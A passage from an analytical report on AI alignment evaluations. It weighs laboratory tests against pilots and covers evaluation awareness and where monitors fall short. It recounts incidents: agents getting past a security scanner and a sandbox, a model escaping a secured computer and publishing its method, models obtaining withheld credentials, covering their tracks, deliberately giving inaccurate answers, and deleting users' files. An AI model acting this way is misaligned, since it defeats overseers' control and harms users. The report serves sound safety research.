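| Falsifying data labels (Apollo Research) | 36 | 0.17 |
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3 | 29.2 |

The honeypot and AISI's simulation both give the model a very hard hacking exercise and a forbidden target that might help with it. Although they seem to test the same thing, a developer that had run only the honeypot would have thought that Astra respected the limits of an exercise and Sol did not, whereas the simulation alone would have made Astra look like the worse of the two.

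One explanation is that Astra learned to avoid the kind of system the honeypot imitates but didn't learn the wider rule. OpenAI designed that test after the Hugging Face incident and trained Astra against cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, though it says it did not build training environments to match the honeypot. The two tests also differ in their instructions, their simulated tools and how far the forbidden target is from the exercise, so we can't tell from the results whether this explanation is right. OpenAI notes that the honeypot covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about anything else.

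A weakness of AISI's simulation is that it was possible only because models had already attacked real projects. According to Help Net Security, AISI said that evaluators must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, and called this an urgent and open question. The list of triggers described in the last section grows mainly by adding triggers that have already caused trouble.

Mougan and colleagues want evaluations to be realistic, specific to the risk, rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in a model. Astra never failed three of the seven tests, so those three can show that a successor is worse than Astra but not that it is better.

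### Short scenes and missing tools

Several of these tests start late in a task. The tests with blocked commands and warnings start when the model reaches the barrier, so they don't show what it would do after six hours of its own failed attempts. OpenAI's replays of past coding work use real tasks but have a similar limit. They keep the earlier conversation fixed and let the new model produce only the last turn, so the model that did the original work made all the earlier choices.

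Tests may also stop too soon. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes the ability they measure. An agent may reach the cap while still trying legitimate methods, before it would have tried a forbidden one.

A test's surroundings can also be unconvincing. OpenAI checked its replays by showing Sol a real trajectory and a simulated one and asking which was real. Sol picked the simulation 42.6 per cent of the time; with a perfect imitation, it would have done so 50 per cent of the time. This is fairly close, but the replays reconstruct real workspaces, while a test set in an invented company has no real workspace to copy.

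Tests also miss behaviour when they lack options that agents have in real use. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that its agents communicated with other agents working for the same user in Codex. None of the measurements of agent communication in Astra's card covers this behaviour. One of them uses a simulated message board with improper instructions on it, from which a developer can learn little about how several agents would behave on a shared job.

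Giving agents the tools or access that a test lacked can weaken the test's containment. AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. Some agents then took what AISI calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says Sol was responsible for two of these actions. AISI thinks the instructions may have contributed, because they named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain what the agents could do on the internet. A laboratory test this realistic carries one of the main risks of a pilot, harm to outsiders, without doing any useful work for users.

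### Measuring evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The easiest way to measure this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, is to ask the model to estimate the probability that it is being tested. But the question itself may raise the suspicion, and the model may not answer truthfully.

Evaluators more often have another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. It found them in 50.6 per cent of runs at Astra's highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time for testing.

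The rate was much lower in OpenAI's replays of real coding tasks, at 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol. In the original work it was 0.76 per cent, so models occasionally mistook real work for a test. (Several models had produced the original work, so the comparison with Astra isn't exact.) OpenAI also uses a broader measure, metagaming, which counts any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. The replays and real use had almost identical rates of metagaming. Whether evaluators conclude that a replay seems real to a model therefore depends partly on what they count as suspicion.

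A model may write that a task looks like a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore separately counts oversight gaming, where the model seems to act on that thought in a way that undermines the test result. Another model judges this from the first model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not establish that the thought caused the behaviour.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting misalignment. OpenAI found that Astra could control the content of its reasoning better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI said that if Astra covertly underperformed in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

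Researchers can get around this problem by reading the model's internal activity. They record it on material that is plainly a test and material that plainly isn't, then look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then search for that pattern in transcripts where the model wrote nothing about testing. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, and also looked in training transcripts for signs that the model was thinking about its grader without mentioning it. However, the pattern may reflect something that merely accompanies tests, such as unusually tidy prose.

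A model may also have good evidence that it is being tested. AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

### Suppressing the awareness

None of these measures shows how awareness changes behaviour. To find out, researchers can run the same scenarios with and without suppressing the pattern linked to awareness. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 2 per cent of normal runs and 6 per cent of runs with the pattern suppressed. The model may have misbehaved less in the normal runs because of its awareness, but interfering with a model's activity can also make it behave worse in general. Researchers therefore need a third set of runs in which they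 suppress an unrelated pattern by the same amount. If the rate in those runs stays near 2 per cent, awareness is the more likely explanation.

Anthropic experimented with suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, including during the model's 24-hour review. It judged the review successful, then opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. Even if a model behaves well under suppression, some doubt remains, because it may represent its suspicion in more than one way and the researchers may have suppressed only one of them.

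As a simpler check on its replays, OpenAI set aside every task in which either model had shown written signs of awareness. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misalignment than Sol, similar to the 53 per cent on all tasks. Written awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better record, although unwritten awareness still could. The monitor that raised the flags also relied on the models' reasoning. Astra writes less incriminating reasoning, so part of its apparent improvement may be a change in what the monitor could see.

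### When awareness makes a model look worse

The usual worry is that awareness of being tested makes a model look better than it is, so OpenAI looked for oversight gaming in runs that graders had marked as aligned.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may see no harm in an attack. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in them. If it attacked only after correctly concluding that they were simulated, its high failure rate would be much weaker evidence about how it would behave on real networks. AISI had not resolved this question when OpenAI published the card, and was running further experiments.

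But a model can be wrong about what is real. In four incidents during hacking evaluations at Anthropic, the evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. AISI adds, in OpenAI's card, that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they took unauthorised actions in earlier incidents. So it is only partly reassuring to learn that a model misbehaved because it thought it was in a simulation, since a model that becomes reckless whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous wherever it can mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

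Models that recognise a test do not reliably behave well either. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model may prioritise reaching the answer over appearing well behaved, or may not treat a shortcut as wrong.

Successive models are especially hard to compare because they have grown more suspicious that they are being tested, so less of the resulting distortion cancels out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most alignment tests. It argues that equal scores then mean alignment has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible if awareness mainly improves behaviour in tests, but equal scores could mean alignment has improved if awareness mainly makes models careless in simulations.

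### Scenarios that provoke too much

Even a model that doesn't suspect a test may do things in one that it would rarely do in ordinary use, because evaluators chose the situation to provoke them. OpenAI repeatedly revised its message-board test to draw out bad behaviour. It selected the tasks in a test of dishonest coding reports for the same purpose, and doesn't expect the rates to match those in real use. When it replayed 54,218 ordinary staff tasks, it flagged serious misalignment in 0.135 per cent of Sol's runs and 0.063 per cent of Astra's. Sol's failure rate on the honeypot was about 400 times as high as its rate in the replays. The two rates count different behaviour, so the ratio is not a conversion factor, but the gap shows that a rate from a test designed to provoke failures is a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

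Evaluators also remove protections that real users have. In the workplace tests, Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8 per cent of runs without instructions on when to ask for approval. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rate was 8.0 per cent. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Developers learn more about a model's own tendencies by testing without the instructions, but the results exaggerate the failures that users would see, more so for Sol than for Astra.

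AISI's simulation had no person who could refuse Astra's requests. In 81 per cent of cases, according to the card, Astra asked for permission before it attacked, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a closely watched pilot, somebody could have said no, but an agent working overnight for a busy engineer would be in much the same position as Astra was in the simulation.

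In the worked example, these errors reduce the laboratory test's value. Suppose half the misaligned models it would have caught recognise the test and behave well. It then flags 20 per cent of misaligned models instead of 40, and its net value at a prior of 5 per cent falls from 14.25 to 4.25. A pilot with a harm of 50 would then have to catch only 27 per cent of misaligned models to be the better choice, instead of 47 per cent, provided that its safeguards don't also let models recognise it as a test.

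Too much provocation can make the test worthless. Suppose the scenarios are so contrived that 30 per cent of sound models fail instead of 5, while the test still catches 40 per cent of misaligned ones. An alarm now raises the probability of misalignment only from 5 to 6.6 per cent. That is below the release limit of 9.1 per cent, so the developer should release the model whatever the result. If the provocation also raised the detection rate to 70 per cent, the test would be worth 5.5 after its fee, much less than the original test.

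To interpret Astra's 29.2 per cent, a developer would need to know how often a well-aligned model would attack in the same simulation. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, so the scenario does not lead every model to complete one. But GPT-5.5 is an older model, and its result may be due more to a lack of skill than to a lack of inclination to attack.

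## What limited use has revealed that tests missed

Developers rarely get to compare their test conclusions about a model with how it then behaves in real use, but Anthropic could in early 2026. It tested the first usable version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before deciding that staff could use it. Six weeks later, it reported that staff use had produced a few dozen incidents it considered significant, and that the 24-hour review had caught none of the most concerning behaviour.

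### A day of tests before staff use

Reviewers completed the dozen or so assessments in one day. Security specialists tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights and the company's most important cryptographic keys. Other reviewers looked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities, and measured how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down. They also ran the new model on a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents.

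Anthropic says the reviewers found no evidence of a coherent hidden aim. The model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about malicious instructions instead of following them. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The reviewers recommended going ahead.

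### What staff use turned up

One researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model shut down everyone's similar jobs. While preparing code for another employee, it published the code on a public website, which the user had not wanted. Several times it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a few cases it seemed to cover its tracks. Once, after coming across the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden route, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that this answer should not be too accurate.

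After a long investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate aim. Nearly all the incidents, including all the severe ones, involved early versions. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response, and considers the final version much improved but not free of the problem.

An automated monitor reviewed most of the transcripts from staff members' agents afterwards, so Anthropic could publish rates as well as anecdotes. The table shows these rates alongside those for similar behaviour during training.

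| Behaviour | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round network restrictions | Training | About 0.05 per cent of episodes |
| Succeeding in getting round them | Training | About 0.01 per cent of episodes |
| Gaining more access when blocked | Training | About 0.2 per cent of episodes |
| Trying to get round restrictions | Staff use | Below 0.01 per cent of completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Staff use | Below 0.01 per cent of completions |
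| Clear dishonesty | Staff use | Below 0.0002 per cent of completions |
| Transferring data without authorisation | Staff use | Below 0.0002 per cent of completions |

A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds of them. If a task takes 200, a behaviour that occurs in 0.01 per cent of completions could occur in almost 2 per cent of tasks. By the rule of three, a one-day review was too small to reliably detect the rarest behaviours in the table.

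### Why the review missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic's main explanation is that the review put too little pressure on the model in long-running tasks, which worried the company most. The auditing model's difficulty with long pretences and the small number of testers both contributed. The 24-hour limit also encouraged everyone to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic later wished it had rehearsed the evaluations on an earlier version of the model to find faults in the tests.

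But laboratory work had also produced warnings. Researchers sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, so they must have had a hundred or more examples of the model trying to get round network restrictions. Anthropic says that such signs raised some concern at the time, but that it was unclear whether the behaviour would carry over to real use. Staff use showed that it did. Confirming a suspicion is a smaller achievement than discovering an unknown behaviour, but it led Anthropic to alter the training and to urge its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

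Staff also came to rely on the new model, gave it broader permissions and checked on it less often. All the versions in use looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, on every test that isolated the model's tendencies. But evaluators decide what a model can access and do before a test begins, so their results cannot show how much more freedom users will allow once they find the model reliable. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs.

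In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Verma and Tkeshelashvili, of the Institute for Security and Technology, object to the mountaineering comparison. Clients can choose to stay off the mountain, they argue, whereas people's dependence on AI is more like passengers' dependence on an aircraft's engine. They conclude that testing before deployment remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

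The Mythos case is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears. A small group tested the model for one day, whereas the company used successive versions for weeks. Anthropic puts the rate of clear cover-ups at below one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Since the monitor did find some, it must have covered more than a million transcripts. A longer review with more transcripts might have found some of the same behaviour. It would still have needed better tests, because the automated audits that Anthropic ran regularly during training had not shown how severe the problem could be.

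### Two pilots of one model

Some outside partners also used early versions of Claude Mythos Preview in a small pilot, which produced no reports of serious incidents. If Anthropic had relied on that pilot alone, it would have missed the problems the model was causing inside the company.

The partners may have given the model fewer tasks, or safer ones. They also had to notice and report problems themselves, whereas a monitor was reading the staff's transcripts. OpenAI's experience suggests that this difference matters. According to AINews, a monitor at OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of coding trajectories from staff use over about five months and consistently did better than employees' own reports. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate red-teaming, and none at the highest level. In the worked example, the pilot caught 80 per cent of misaligned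 models, but that rate is for a pilot with monitoring, and the same users could catch far fewer without it.

Monitors also miss incidents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two cases in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor's first stage flagged both, but a later stage, which selects what researchers see, did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed that stage to look for routes to catastrophe. The monitor also did not cover some staff use, and a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking it found several new weaknesses. The published rates therefore include only what the monitor detected, and the true rates could be higher.

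Anthropic treats monitored staff use as its main protection against evaluation awareness, calling such data "inherently immune" to the problem. This is slightly overstated, since models sometimes mistake real work for a test. Anthropic also concedes that ordinary work may be less varied and less adversarial than its audits. It relies more on audits to find a model that is misaligned nearly everywhere, and more on monitored staff use to find misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances.

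One of Anthropic's experiments shows how this division can fail. Researchers deliberately trained a model to put faults into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour. The monitor could recognise it, but staff work at the time did not create the conditions that triggered it. A pilot would have found no problem until somebody introduced a new tool or way of working that created those conditions.

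### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that it trained to work alone for very long periods, and that had become known in the spring of 2026 for disproving a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. During limited, monitored use by staff, it did things that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

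In one published example, the model was given a problem to solve, found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI's existing controls examined one action at a time.

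The company then turned the incidents into tests. It found that a model which did better on these tests also behaved more safely when staff resumed using it, which is some evidence that the tests captured the real problem. It also noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and found that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A new monitor follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it, and users can now inspect long sessions more easily.

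Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. The low rating seems generous, because only luck prevented the damage.

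OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after staff regained access. It did not say how many tasks this covered, so an outsider cannot work out how high the rate could still be. The statement covers only staff use and excludes the Hugging Face breach of the same month, which OpenAI says happened during evaluations.

### When a test has real affordances

OpenAI's most striking example comes from an internal evaluation, although OpenAI presents its case as a lesson about deployment. The task was a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the competition's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After an hour of trying, the model got past the sandbox and submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier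 models had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite the OpenAI model's submission, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same competition. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

Anthropic's best-known incident also began in a test. A simulated user asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, reaching the researcher by email. Then, without being asked, it published details of its method on several obscure public websites.

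Evaluators chose the task in both cases, so the events count as laboratory evaluation under this report's definitions. But the models worked for a long time on computers from which they could reach the outside world, much as they would for a real user. Evaluators may therefore be able to learn some of what these companies learned from use by building longer tests with real tools, though such tests would carry some of a pilot's risk. Users' own choices are harder to build into a test. A user may make an ambiguous request, an engineer may give a warning they think is clear enough, or someone may decide to stop watching.

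### Chat products and failures that users enjoy

The same pattern appeared in chatbots before agents were in wide use. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within days, some had published long conversations in which it became hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that in chats of 15 or more questions, the model could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for general conversation and entertainment. It soon limited chats to five turns, and said that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Evaluators could easily have tested long chats if they had expected users to have them.

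Bing's failure was obvious to the person talking to it, but the failure of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was not. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline tests had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives an update to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

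OpenAI's small trial with users also failed to reveal the model's sycophancy, so this case counts against the idea that limited deployment reveals what tests miss. The trial measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. In this instance a few testers in the laboratory gave a better warning than the trial did, and OpenAI later said that such judgements should be able to block a release.

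### Searching for failures that nobody has listed

OpenAI has since tried to learn more from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and consider whether ChatGPT might have caused this. The models then group the suspected failures into themes, without needing to be told which failures to expect.

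Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one example, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet program that would delete selected data. ChatGPT assumed the user wanted to delete whole rows and supplied a program with no backup. The mistake became visible only when the user ran the program and complained of losing everything. In another example, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver later, which it could not do. The user waited for hours.

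These cases show that real use can reveal more about even a short exchange, because laboratory tests rarely show what happens after somebody follows the advice. Not all of the failures are misalignment as this report defines it. Outdated information about an earthquake and tiresome offers of further help have more to do with ability or style.

A factor of two is a fairly weak signal. Suppose the user's mood worsens in one conversation in 20, and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere. Reading only those conversations would cover 5 per cent of the traffic and find a little under 10 per cent of the violations. The method is useful for discovering kinds of failure, since one example may be enough to prompt a new test, but it cannot estimate how common they are. Sheahan also reports that the search reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone.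 Stronger models were better at finding real problems without false alarms and at judging how serious they were.

Anthropic's research suggests that a search that starts from unhappy users would miss many potentially harmful conversations, as OpenAI's user trial missed GPT-4o's flattery. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. A pilot of 1,000 conversations would have only about an even chance of containing one of the severe cases, and its user might well give the exchange a thumbs-up.

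Anthropic's studies use AI models to classify conversations so that researchers don't have to read people's private chats. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus, McCain and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on about 308,000 conversations to catalogue the values that Claude expressed. Most matched what the company had trained for. A few small groups of conversations showed values such as dominance and amorality, most likely because users had deliberately bypassed the model's safeguards, which would make them cases of misuse. Studies of this kind can find unwanted behaviour without establishing whether it originated with the user or the model.

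*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. Most people in a two-week pilot will still be approving each step, and if the pilot has a clean record, that will be partly because of their approvals.

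### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

In July 2026 several developers complained that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, had destroyed their data. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, an incident the AI Incident Database dates to 10 July. He acknowledged that he had been using full-access mode, in which the agent works directly on the user's computer. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two more complaints, one from a Brazilian developer who lost the contents of a live database and one from a developer who recovered his files from backups.

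OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports. Most involved full-access mode without a sandbox or the automatic review of risky actions, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and accidentally deleted the user's home folder, which OpenAI called "an honest mistake." Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* adds that the company described such incidents as extremely rare and promised further safeguards. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it.

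OpenAI had warned of this kind of behaviour, though not of this particular fault. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day before Shumer's loss, says that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and mentions carelessness with potentially destructive actions. When OpenAI replayed staff coding sessions with the new model, it found more behaviour at severity level 3, its label for acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of actual staff use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote machines, and when Sol could not find them it wiped three others, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model, especially on long tasks, and stressed that absolute rates remained low.

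A laboratory test was consistent with this. It measures whether a model can complete a task without overwriting changes that evaluators have planted. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, a difference that OpenAI called slight. The corresponding failure scores are 0.17 and 0.12, so Sol's is about 40 per cent higher. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, and had trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them.

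The warning was also public before most people could use the model. An earlier version of the card accompanied a limited preview open only to users approved by the White House. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi concluded from that card that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying.

So laboratory tests and the pilot had both revealed the general tendency. They may have missed the home-folder mistake because the incidents OpenAI published from staff use involved remote machines and research jobs, whereas Shumer lost the files on his own computer. OpenAI cautioned that internal results were a poor direct measure of safety outside the company. Ordinary users may also have provided evidence. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, someone using an earlier model reported that Codex had gone far beyond a project folder and deleted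 700 gigabytes, though nobody seems to have verified the report.

Only part of the model's behaviour in the deletions looks like misalignment. Confusing two folders is a lapse of ability, but running an irreversible command without checking its target, on a computer where the user has removed every protection, resembles the carelessness that OpenAI had classed as misaligned in staff use. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that the complaints were not statistically reliable evidence against the model, and OpenAI has not said how many sessions ran without incident.

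OpenAI had useful evidence before release, but it published that evidence as advice to users and did not add a check to full-access mode until later. More pilot data would not have helped much unless it had also led the company to act. The worked example assumes that a developer who receives an alarm withholds the model. OpenAI instead judged the rate low enough to continue, which may have been reasonable for most users but was a bad tradeoff for those without backups.

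### Failures that the tests did catch

All these accounts come from the companies involved, which have a stake in how people read them. OpenAI has long argued for learning through deployment, and it defends that policy at the end of its report on the long-running model. Anthropic's account is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because the company admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. But each company chose which incidents to describe and decided how severe they were.

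Staff receive a model only after it has passed its tests, so almost any serious failure they find will be one that the tests missed. A developer that repaired 200 faults in the laboratory and found 5 in its pilot could report that deployment revealed failures the tests had missed. So could a developer with much worse tests that repaired 5 and found 200. Outsiders would need to know how many failures the tests had caught to tell the two apart.

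Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next. A developer could treat kinds of failure in the same way by testing and piloting one version of a model and logging everything before repairing it. If the tests find 40 kinds of failure, the pilot finds 25 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

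40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The two methods together have found 55 failures, so about 45 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that a failure that appears in a test is neither more nor less likely to appear in use. If obvious failures turn up in both places and subtle ones in neither, the true number will be higher.

Such a log would also show how much each method adds to the other, a figure missing from the worked example that combined a test with a pilot. A developer could leave known faults unrepaired to keep the count only if they were minor, because users would be exposed to them. The GPT-5.6 card comes closest to such a log. OpenAI compared replays with monitored staff use and found a similar increase in severe behaviour in both, but the card does not list which failures appeared in only one.

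## Test forecasts checked against real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that forecasts how often users will see a failure, which a developer can check against later use. The method, developed at OpenAI and called deployment simulation, gives an unreleased model real conversations that people had with its predecessor. Failure rates on invented or deliberately difficult tasks can't be checked in this way because they don't forecast how often users will see the failure. If deployment simulation's forecasts are accurate, a developer can learn much of what a pilot would show without exposing anybody to the new model.

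### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service and GPT-5.4 is nearly ready for release. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, which no user receives.

An automated audit then searches the replies for previously unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any that matter to their list. For each kind, they write and then freeze instructions for a grader model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

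Keeping the grader's instructions fixed prevents a change in the grader from looking like a change in the model. But the forecast and the measured rate then share the grader's errors. If the grader misses nine out of ten lies, the two rates can match and still be only a tenth of the true rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, the Codex coding tool, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate speech or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Eight are misaligned behaviours, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model has not, and one is written awareness of being tested. Much of the disallowed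 content is closer to misuse than to misalignment, because the user asked for it.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test of the method, since the researchers made the others after the event. They publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

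### Forecasting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues forecast whether a behaviour would become more common by comparing its simulated rates in the old and new models. They compared these forecasts with those from one of OpenAI's existing tests for disallowed content, which uses hard prompts from conversations in which earlier models had answered badly. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times.

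This comparison overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. The simulation's correct forecasts for extremism depend on very few replies, because it replayed about 200,000 conversations per deployment and put the rates at 2 in 100,000 or lower. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 changes right and the hard prompts got 7. The comparison also leaves out misalignment, which the hard prompts don't cover. Across all 20 categories, including misaligned behaviour, the simulation correctly forecast 84 per cent of the changes that large.

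Before release, a developer can see which simulated rates change by a factor of 1.5 or more, but not which real rates will. In the rounded figures that Williams and colleagues publish for disallowed content, the simulated rate changed that much in 12 of 27 cases. The real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12, but by a factor of 1.5 or more in only 7. A large simulated change is therefore a reasonable warning, but about two times in five the real change was smaller than a factor of 1.5 or went the other way.

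### Forecasting the rate

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

A simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, proved hard to beat. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

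−(K × ln f + (N − K) × ln(1 − f)) / N

Here f is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies graded and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the statistical test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
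|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misreported tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. For untrue statements, it forecast that the rate would halve, but the real rate rose. These two results roughly cancel in the average score, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the simulation's remaining deficit. Part of the error on untrue statements may come from the measurement, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations makes the grader flag fabrications that aren't there.

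The no-change forecast does well because many rates changed little. But it never predicts a change, so a developer relying on it would make the same decision about every new model. By the reasoning of the worked example, it therefore has no value for the release decision. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

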